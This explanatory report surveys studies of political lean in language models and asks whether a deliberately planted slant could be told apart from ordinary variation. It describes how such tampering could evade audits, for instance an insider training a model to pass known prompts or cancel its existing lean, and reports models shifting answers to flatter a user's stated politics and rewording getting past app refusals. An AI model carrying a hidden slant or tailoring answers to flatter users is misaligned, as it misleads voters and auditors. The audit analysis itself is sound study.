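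According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Neither model, then, was simply predicting the winner. Parikh said, however, that Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

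Both models could search the web. GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39 per cent of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23 per cent. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search switched off. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's comes from its searches. The conclusion about GPT is well supported, but the one about Grok is less certain because its 27 refusals reveal little about which side it would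 have taken. Grok also chooses its own search terms, and training or instructions could have shaped those choices.

UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (the fragments of text that models process) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions. The extra tokens may be harmless technical directions, but nobody outside the company can check.

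#### Does the app behave the same way?

OpenAI objected that Convovo had used its API, which lets software developers send prompts directly to a model. Most people use the ChatGPT app instead. When Convovo asked the ChatGPT and Grok apps the same question, both declined to recommend a candidate. Parikh replied that simple rewording got past these refusals and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched his earlier results.

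CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of the ChatGPT app by researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days before the vote, 160 users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Each user asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3, favouring the Democratic side, to +3, favouring the Republican side. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on that scale.

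The team repeated the exercise a week after the election with 167 users, asking whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, and that most of the matches were Democrats. ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that had appeared in 78 per cent of its voting-advice answers before the election. The past tense of the new questions may explain part of the change. The priorities the researchers wrote into the questions, such as the cost of childcare, may also suit one party's platform better.

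These results support OpenAI's claim that its users are seldom simply told to vote for someone. But this may happen to people who talk to a chatbot for longer. Asharq Al-Awsat's *36 % من المشاركين استعانوا بالذكاء الاصطناعي لاختيار مرشحي مجلس الشيوخ* describes a Yale University study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users. When users explained their views and then asked for a candidate, ChatGPT recommended one in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations favoured a party.

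Anthropic has made a similar objection about API testing. It said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in a study of factual errors about voting, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The non-profit responsible for the study replied that it had compared the API with the web version and found similar results. For a government office, the API may be the more relevant test, because a ministry that builds its own drafting tool on a commercial model will usually connect through an API. If the ministry asks the tool to rank three policies, that request is closer to a forced choice than to an open question about politics.

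### Other countries' politics

American tests find so many left-leaning models partly because they compare models with only two parties. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before the September 2026 election in Sweden, where eight parties held seats in parliament. It combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from popular online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each prompt had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. Of the resulting 148,302 requests, 146,350 returned usable text.

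Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of five stances, from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues turned the stances into numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each issue. They then measured how far each model's averages were from each party's positions on 97 of the proposals, using only the neutral prompts. On this measure, a model leans towards a party if it is closer to that party than to its rivals.

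All six models came numerically closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences were tiny. Grok 4.3 was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most models are near the centre of Swedish politics.

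The distance measure makes that conclusion less secure. The voter guides record parties as agreeing or disagreeing, mildly or completely, but never as neutral. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would therefore be placed closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party believed. GPT wrote mainly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, so this effect may explain much of its position. Bruinsma and colleagues have also not yet finished checking the automatic sorting against human readers.

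The study's results on single issues are more informative. Grok averaged +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models together averaged −0.03. Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, and the others scored +0.83. On repealing the law that lets people change their legal gender, Grok scored +1.92 and the others +0.79. The other five tended to support both the third gender and the repeal, which suggests that they mostly wrote in favour of whatever the prompt mentioned, while Grok took the conservative side both times. Grok was also more favourable than the others to deportation for minor offences and to prison sentences for children.

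The same version of Grok looks different when tested on French laws. Social Mag's *Huit IA testées sur des lois françaises votent toutes au centre-gauche* describes an experiment in which four doctoral students at Inria Bordeaux, a computer science institute, had eight models vote on 301 texts adopted since 2017. All eight, including Grok 4.3, landed between the Greens and the centrist MoDem party. Every text had already passed, many under centrist governments, so a model that tends to approve texts would end up near the centre for that reason alone.

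Barmettler (2026) compared two kinds of test on 66 models from 27 families. On abstract political questionnaires, the models clustered on the centre-left. On actual Swiss referendums, their votes were centrist and favoured the status quo. Grok and Mistral voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the referendums, whichever side had proposed the change.

Political lean also varies with where a model comes from. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested favoured Democratic over Republican positions. The Western models differed from one another on economics, while the Chinese models leaned more strongly towards socialism.

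### The developers' own figures

The companies report much less bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) cites a Forum AI study in which four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources in 90 per cent of their answers about elections. Both figures could be correct, since they measure different things. Forum AI counted an answer with a factual error or a poor source as a failure even if it favoured no side. OpenAI divided the number of biased responses by the number of all responses, few of which concern politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones.

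OpenAI also tested its models with about 500 prompts on political and cultural topics, some similar to what most users might ask and others deliberately provocative. It wrote five prompts for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of its own models, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower.

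These scores measure the severity of bias, so 0.1 does not mean that one answer in ten is biased. They also don't show which side the bias favours. A model that flatters liberals and conservatives equally will score badly even though it has no lean, while one that nudges every answer slightly towards one party may score well. OpenAI did find that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. But the test leaves out web search, where Grok's lean in the Convovo study apparently arose.

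OpenAI chose the questions, wrote the reference answers that guided the grading and supplied the grader. The Brookings researchers complain that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains its evaluation well enough for outsiders to tell whether a developer could game it or whether it has been independently audited. They add that OpenAI offers no way to reproduce its work.

Anthropic told Schaul that it tests Claude extensively for bias before every launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the company's aim to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor." Anthropic's public test uses matched pairs, and a model scores high if it handles both sides equally well. Phan and colleagues' results show that this test can be lenient compared with an outsider's. Before they retrained it, Qwen3-14B scored 82 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's set and 20.9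 per cent for consistent sentiment on theirs. A developer and a critic can therefore honestly report very different scores for the same model.

| Study | What the researchers tested | What counts as a lean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization Research Lab | 24 models, 30 questions, 10,007 US readers | Slant that readers perceive | Mostly left; Google and DeepSeek neutral on average |
| Schaul | 6 models, answers of up to 30 words | Arguments from one side only | Left only in 7 to 80% of answers |
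| Brookings | 7 chatbots, two political quizzes | Position on the quiz's scale | Mostly left; Arya far right; Grok differed by quiz |
| Convovo, in IBTimes UK | 2 models, nearly 500 US races | Party of the candidate named | Grok 92% Republican; GPT 97% Democratic |
| CITP Blog | ChatGPT in 160 users' own accounts | AI judges' rating from −3 to +3 | With memory on, a slight shift towards the user's party |
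| Bruinsma and colleagues | 6 models, 148,302 requests in Swedish | Distance from parties' positions | No party significantly closer; Grok apart on some issues |
| Social Mag | 8 models, 301 French texts | Simulated votes | All centre-left |
| Barmettler | 66 models, questionnaires and Swiss referendums | Answers and simulated votes | Centre-left on questionnaires, centrist on referendums |
| OpenAI | 4 of its own models, about 500 prompts | Severity of five faults, from 0 to 1 | At worst 0.138 for older models; GPT-5 about 30% lower |

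### What a planted slant could hide behind

Someone accused of slanting a model to the left could point out that most models already lean that way. Someone accused of slanting one to the right could point to Grok, which favours Republicans in American races and takes conservative positions on Swedish migration policy. A lean in either direction would therefore not be enough to identify a tampered model. The size of the lean might not be enough either, because in Schaul's test, turning three of a model's balanced answers into one-sided ones would move its score by ten points, while untampered models may be more than seventy points apart.

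A developer accused of planting slant could also pick a favourable test, because the same model can score very differently on different tests. Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning answers 40 per cent of the time in Schaul's test, voted with the French centre-left and stood out as conservative in Sweden. Vetto, an evaluation company, had five models hold political conversations of 26 to 30 messages and ranked Grok 4.3 the most neutral, with a pass rate of 72 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in Schaul's test, came last with 30 per cent. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, Grok 4.3 had the lowest sentiment score of any frontier model.

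A model's position on one issue can be more revealing than its overall score. The Decoder points out that Grok took a purely right-leaning position on trans rights in the Washington Post test, in line with Elon Musk's public stance, and infers that someone deliberately intervened on that topic. The match is suggestive, but the test had around 30 questions and Musk comments on so many issues that some agreement is likely by chance. The inference would be stronger if someone had predicted the match before the test.

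The Swedish data give a rough idea of how large a slant on one issue would have to be to stand out. On average, Claude's and Gemini's positions differed from the other models' by about 0.24 on a scale from −2 to +2. Grok's gap of 1.25 on reporting migrants is far larger, even considering that Bruinsma and colleagues picked out the widest gaps among 107 issues. But if someone tampered with a model so that one text in twenty flipped from entirely against a proposal to entirely for it, the model's average would rise by only 0.2, less than the ordinary difference between companies' models.

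An auditor could avoid some of this variation by comparing a model with its own earlier version. That works best if the model otherwise stays the same, but deployed models change. Infobae's *La IA está cambiando las elecciones y la política* (2025) describes a project that put more than 12,000 election questions to about a dozen models almost daily from July 2024 and collected over 16 million answers. Answers to identical questions changed over time, sometimes abruptly. Some changes coincided with updates the developers had announced, and others had no clear explanation.

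## How much the measured lean depends on the test

A model's score can also change within a single test when researchers alter details unrelated to politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this effect in eight models with publicly downloadable weights, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements yield two scores from −10 to +10, one for economic left to right and the other for libertarian to authoritarian.

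The researchers varied the language, the instructions, the order of the answers and their labels, such as letters or numbers. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sampled 300 for each model, spread evenly across the possibilities. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of collecting written answers.

Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average. But changing the test's language alone often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, and changing the instructions or answer labels also had clear effects. These shifts are large compared with the lean itself, which for Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized model, averaged −2.73 on the economic scale.

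The order of the options can even make a model that ignores the questions appear to lean. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social scale, which looks like a marked authoritarian lean. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options and labels in some of the prompts so that this habit would average out to zero. But an auditor who saw only the final score could then mistake a model that ignores the questions for a neutral one. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction exactly half the time, the rate expected from random answers.

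### Language

Debevc and colleagues translated one questionnaire into 14 languages and found that the scores shifted but their overall character changed little. Language can matter more when the questions concern a dispute between countries. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) combined 60 issues from American and Chinese news with 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or a report outline. With three framings of each issue and versions in English and Chinese, this gave 36,000 prompts per model.

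On issues that concern China, the lean of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, reversed between English and Chinese. In English, 11 per cent of its texts were favourable and 33 per cent critical, while in Chinese 31 per cent were favourable and 18 per cent critical. DeepSeek-V3's purely favourable texts on the same issues rose from 10.9 per cent in English to 30.2 per cent in Chinese. Another model sorted all these texts, but it matched human readers about equally well in both languages, so sorting errors are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

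Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with the effect of a model's country of origin. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Switching language changed the distribution of stances by 0.0663 on average, and switching between American and Chinese models changed it by 0.0559. The difference is small, and two models from each country are too few to generalise from. On most American issues, origin mattered more than language. Still, an auditor who tested GPT-4o-mini only in Chinese might suspect a planted slant towards Beijing, and the same test in English would suggest the opposite.

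### Wording

Political opponents often use different words for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms, for example "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They asked ten models these questions, which covered ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. On average, the two vocabularies produced answers 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale.

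Part of this may be a reasonable response to a different question, because contested terms are seldom exact synonyms, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge. They found a larger gap, 1.14 points, when the questions contained opposing assumptions, for example that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy. But those questions made different claims, and a model that agreed with both would appear to have changed its position.

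The choice of questionnaire has a similar effect. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, but gave the opposite answer to an item on government assistance from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. Two auditors using respectable surveys to ask about welfare could therefore report opposite leans.

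Some of these reversals cancel out in a total score. If a change of vocabulary pushes three answers left and three others right, the average over 62 questions barely moves. This is reassuring when measuring a model's overall position, but less so when looking for a slant on rent policy, where all the evidence comes from a handful of questions.

### The person who seems to be asking

Models also adjust their answers to the user. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires, changing only one introductory sentence. On 500 questions that divide American voters, they checked whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans.

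| Introduction | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The user is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the result with no introduction |
| The user is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| The user is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence from a Republican therefore moved all six models across the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models assume a left-leaning questioner when nobody is named. Even with no introduction, the models chose the option that Democrats prefer 75 per cent of the time when asked what the questioner wanted to hear. When asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic.

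The shift is well established, but this explanation is less certain. The two researchers note that a model's account of its reasons may not match what produced its answer. The models with the strongest left lean also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which the researchers take as a sign of accommodation. But they measured the movement by subtracting the original lean, so random errors in measuring that lean would create some correlation on their own. Six models are too few to rule this out.

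Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the same kind of movement when they supplied a short biography of the user. Every model with enough data moved left for a stated liberal and right for a stated conservative, and stated ideology mattered more than race, gender, age or education. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) also found the effect in debates with a simulated user. It paired every political orientation with both progressive and conservative positions. By the end, the models had adopted the progressive position in 68.4 per cent of cases and the conservative one in 26.7 per cent. Even when the position was the same, the user's politics affected the result.

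A ministry's staff reveal a lot about themselves in their requests, including which minister they work for. An auditor whose prompts read like an audit may therefore measure a lean that officials never see.

### Answer format and repetition

Some models refuse to answer in the format a test requires. In *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs*, Hanna and Hanna (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test in French and required numeric answers only. Claude did not comply, so it has no score. The 11 systems that complied each took the test 20 times, and their results were broadly stable but still varied noticeably between runs. The amount of variation depends on the model. In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024), one Qwen model's answers had 14 times the variance of a Mistral model's over repeated trials.

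Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, mostly replaces variation between runs with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. At zero temperature, a model always gives its most probable answer, so repeated runs look almost identical. But if two options are almost equally probable, a trivial change to the prompt can switch the answer from one to the other. The total uncertainty in the larger models' scores stayed roughly the same at every temperature.

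Turning on a model's reasoning mode also changes the result. With Qwen's reasoning mode on, scores varied less between prompts but moved 0.33 points to the left on the economic scale. The two modes used different temperature settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a bigger effect. In chat, it moved all 12 model versions in the authoritarian direction, by 0.59 to 3.12 points.

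### The model or the prompt?

Two large studies appear to disagree about whether measured lean depends more on the model or on the prompt. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, audited 26 models and attributed over 90 per cent of the variance in their scores to which model was tested. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, collected 63,700 responses and attributed 88 to 93 per cent of the variance to the prompt and under 3 per cent to the model.

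The disagreement comes from what each team varied. For only seven of their 26 models, Sakhawat and colleagues put ten introductions with the same meaning before unchanged questions. Bućan and colleagues also used seven models, but they gave each one 12 ideological personas through the system prompt, each telling the model what it believed. The personas ranged from a moderate economic leftist to a hardline social authoritarian, and the team also ran a plain prompt for comparison.

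| | Sakhawat and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in the prompt | Neutral introductions | Ideological personas |
| Variance due to the model | 90.1–98.1% | 0.7–2.5% |
| Variance due to the prompt | 0.4–1.7% | 88.2–93.1% |

An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same models. Suppose two models score 45 and 55 out of 100 with a plain prompt. Each is 5 points from their average, so the difference between models contributes a variance of 5², or 25. Two neutral wordings that move the scores up or down by 1 point contribute 1. The choice of model then explains 25/26 of the variance, or 96 per cent. If a left-wing and a right-wing persona replace the wordings and move the scores by 30 points in opposite directions, they contribute 30², or 900. The choice of model then explains 25/925 of the variance, or 2.7 per cent, although the two models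 are still 10 points apart.

Bućan and colleagues give the same reason for the discrepancy. They concede that the prompt's large share of the variance is "partly by construction", because they chose personas that cover the ideological range. But they insist that the model's small share is a real finding, since a model whose answers stayed fixed would have stood out. They are partly right, because none of the seven models was that rigid, though the model's share would have fallen anyway once the personas added so much variance.

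Neither percentage describes ordinary use, because users seldom begin with a neutral introduction or tell the model to be a revolutionary. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested something in between by asking models to choose between pairs of countries, for example which was more democratic or had the more interesting culture, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 37 per cent of comparisons between tasks showed a statistically significant difference. The figure was 10 per cent for paraphrases and 5 per cent for changes of temperature, the latter being about what chance alone would produce.

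Trhlik and colleagues also asked a question with no task attached. All five models ranked richer northern countries higher with this prompt than they did on average across the tasks. A plain prompt therefore also affects the result, and auditors can't assume that it reveals a model's natural position. The test concerned countries, not parties, but a model's political lean could easily differ in a similar way between a questionnaire and a policy memo.

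In Bućan and colleagues' data, models differed more in how they reacted to particular personas than in where they started. The differences in reaction accounted for 8.4 per cent of the variance on economic questions and 5.1 per cent on social questions. Someone could exploit this by training a model to follow one wing's instructions more readily than the other's. Such a model might show no lean at all when given a plain prompt.

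### The noise floor

Debevc and colleagues divide the uncertainty in a model's score into two parts. One is the model's indecision when the prompt stays the same, and the other is the spread of its average scores across different prompts. An auditor who wants to know whether someone has tampered with a model has to add the spread between models. For a result that is a percentage, such as how often a model prefers one policy, the sum is roughly:

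variance of the measured lean = variance between models + variance between tests + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the share of answers that favour one side and n is the number of independent answers. The last term is sampling error, which shrinks to nearly zero if the auditor asks enough questions. The other two terms do not depend on n and together form the noise floor.

The last term shrinks this way only if the answers are independent. Asking the same 62 questions 80 times yields nearly 5,000 answers, but they only show more precisely how the model responds to those 62. Using many different wordings reduces the spread between tests, provided people can agree on which wordings are fair, but it doesn't reduce the spread between models.

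#### An illustrative audit

Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose between a policy from the building wing and one from the rent-control wing. Also suppose someone has tampered with the model so that it chooses the building wing's policy 2 percentage points more often. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the easy case, the auditor knows that the untampered model would choose each side exactly 50 per cent of the time.

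1. With n independent answers, the standard error of the measured share is 50/√n points.
2. To raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, the auditor flags the model if its share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent, in either direction.
3. To have an 80 per cent chance of catching the tampering, the true shift has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.
4. The shift is 2 points, so 2 = 2.8 × 50/√n. This gives √n = 70 and n = 4,900.

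In the hard case, the auditor has no clean copy of the model and knows only how other models behave. Untampered models average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points between models. We generously assume that the auditor can ask unlimited questions and so measure this model's share perfectly.

1. To flag only 5 per cent of untampered models, the auditor has to allow for 1.96 × 5 = 9.8 points on either side. The model raises an alarm if its share is below 40.2 or above 59.8 per cent.
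2. Tampering adds 2 points to wherever the model would otherwise have been. Tampered models therefore average 52 per cent, with the same standard deviation of 5.
3. The upper limit is (59.8 − 52)/5 = 1.56 standard deviations above their average, and 5.9 per cent of them exceed it.
4. The lower limit is (52 − 40.2)/5 = 2.36 standard deviations below it, and 0.9 per cent fall under it.

The chance of an alarm is thus about 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an untampered model. Some of those alarms would point to the wrong wing. More questions can't help, because the auditor already knows the model's lean exactly but doesn't know what it would have been without the tampering. The tampering would have to shift the model by 2.8 × 5 = 14 points for the auditor to detect it 80 per cent of the time.

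The 5-point spread is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on the test. Törnberg and Schimmel's six models were all within 7 points of one another when the questions had no introduction. In Schaul's test, the shares of purely left-leaning answers had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points, even without Arya. The calculation also assumes that leans follow a bell curve, and a dozen or so major models are too few to confirm that.

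### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor gives the same prompts to a model and its earlier version, any quirks in the questions affect both and mostly cancel out, as does any lean the model has always had. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have proposed common protocols and stability checks for this reason.

If the tampering is the only difference between the two versions, the auditor in the example is almost back in the easy case. Both versions now have sampling error, so detecting a 2-point shift takes about 9,800 answers from each, or fewer if the versions tend to give the same answers to the same questions. This comparison is a strong objection to the claim that planted slant is hidden by ordinary differences between models, and it doesn't require agreement on what counts as neutral.

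But companies rarely change only one thing when they update a model. An update may combine new training text, new raters and a new system prompt, and each can shift the lean unintentionally. The relevant spread is then how much the lean usually changes between versions. The table continues the invented example, again assuming unlimited questions.

| Standard deviation of ordinary changes between versions | Chance of detecting a 2-point slant | Slant with an 80% chance of detection |
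|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 14 points |
| 2 points | 17% | 5.6 points |
| 1 point | 52% | 2.8 points |
| 0.5 points | 98% | 1.4 points |

Little is known about which row is realistic. Outsiders may not know which version they are testing. Hanna and Hanna note that some chat services choose the model automatically, so the version can change between sessions.

The earlier version also has to be clean. If someone tampered with the data before that version was trained, both versions will have the slant and comparing them won't reveal it. An older version is more likely to be clean, but there will also be more ordinary changes between it and the current one.

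The earliest version of a model that an auditor could compare against is the base model, which does not reliably answer questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) addresses this by showing the model how Swiss election candidates answered other political questions, then having it continue the pattern. This makes the outputs of base models easier to compare with those of models that follow instructions. The method could help an auditor find out whether a lean appeared before or after later training, but a lean that appeared afterward was not necessarily planted, because an honest company's feedback training can also change a lean.

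Developers are in a much better position than outsiders because they can save a copy of the model before and after each stage of training, or repeat a suspicious stage without the suspicious data. Comparing two copies that differ only in that stage or data would put the auditor near the bottom of the table. This works only if the company keeps the copies and the person under suspicion does not control them.

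Fixed prompts miss any slant outside the situations they cover, and an insider who knows them can train the model to pass. An auditor can reduce both risks by keeping some of the prompts secret and writing them to resemble real office work.

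## How training data and human feedback produce a lean

A language model's political lean can come from the text it learned from, the people who rated its answers, or tampering. An auditor can rarely identify the cause from the model's answers, because training text and feedback can each produce a lean, often in the same direction. The researchers who have come closest to separating the effects of training text and feedback examined base models, versions saved between training stages, or the training data.

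### Training text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit forums, which gave them six collections of about equal size, and they filtered out hateful posts.

Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' Political Compass Test scores in the same direction as the text. In the clearest case, training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where positive scores are authoritarian and negative ones libertarian. Most shifts were much smaller. Feng and colleagues also tried to create an extreme partisan by training on more text and repeating it more times, but the scores stayed far from either end of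 the scale.

The lean carried over to other tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with sources such as CNN and the New York Times. The right-leaning versions did the opposite.

A newer experiment in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* used current models and a tighter comparison. The researchers trained one copy of each of two Qwen3 models on Wikipedia and another on Grokipedia, the rival encyclopedia from xAI, using the same 52,304 articles from each. They then measured how often each copy accepted arguments from simulated left-leaning and right-leaning users. The smaller model accepted left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users' after training on Wikipedia,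 but 1.2 points less often after training on Grokipedia. For the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia.

This is strong evidence that the text caused the difference, since nothing else changed. It also shows a weakness in testing for neutrality. The larger model looks almost perfectly even-handed after the Grokipedia training. If an insider had secretly run the same training to help a right-wing party, the planted slant would have cancelled the model's existing lean, and the model would have passed a neutrality test.

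Both experiments show the effect that deliberately chosen slanted text can have. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary training data, using a sample of about 1.4 million documents from the data behind three open models. Two language models classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, the only one of the three models whose developers have also published the data for the later training stages.

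| Stage of OLMo 3's training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text, main collection | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Predicting text, smaller filtered collection | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Imitating example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Learning from ranked answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The true ratios may be higher, because the sorting missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a check against human labels.

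Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' answers on eight broad issues, such as migration and welfare. Models tended to take the positions that were common in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. The researchers note that this does not establish cause. Another reason for caution is that the four text-prediction collections are even more similar to one another (an average correlation of 0.96), so a model would match another model's data nearly as well as its own. Still, the imbalance in the data makes an ordinary explanation for a mild left lean very plausible.

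### Ratings and rewards

Human feedback can add a lean of its own. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models with the American public on 1,498 Pew Research Center poll questions. Models trained with human feedback matched the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people more closely than base models did. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, expressed more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden.

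The paper presents that figure as an example of how models with this training generally express only the dominant view of certain groups. If most people in a group approve of a president, the model gives an approving answer almost every time. An extreme score can therefore come from a fairly ordinary majority among the people whose views the model has learned to reproduce. Biden was president at the time, so an auditor looking for secret loyalties might have found the figure alarming.

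Developers usually can't pay people to rate every answer, so many train a reward model on a sample of ratings and use its scores in place of human ratings. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

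The raters' politics might explain this lean, so Fulay and colleagues tried to remove opinion from the training. They trained new reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of model. Eleven of the twelve models still scored left-leaning statements higher. The left lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the models scored right-leaning statements higher.

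Political content in the facts can't be the explanation, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a writing style. A simple model using only short runs of words reproduced the bias on just one of the four sets, so style explains little of the bias on the other three. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual. The researchers acknowledge this kind of problem and leave the cause of the bias open.

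The experiment means that auditors may need to do more than read the training data. An auditor could read every line of those fact sets and find nothing about labour unions, yet the reward model trained on them could still favour unions.

### Which stage adds more

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the base models of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the chat versions that developers had made from them. They had each model support or oppose policies from a large survey of American voters, which let them place models and voters on one scale from about −5 (strongly Democratic) to +5 (strongly Republican).

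The base models were mostly near the centre. On the 2022 survey, the chat versions were further left than their base models, by 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. All three chat versions were near the average strong Democrat. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that later training creates the lean or greatly amplifies it, and that the original training text is not the main source.

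This conclusion is weakened by the fact that base models do not reliably answer questions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that the resulting noise could make a real lean look smaller. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. The other three mostly gave the same answers when the order of the options changed, so their central positions are not just noise, but the size of the shift remains uncertain.

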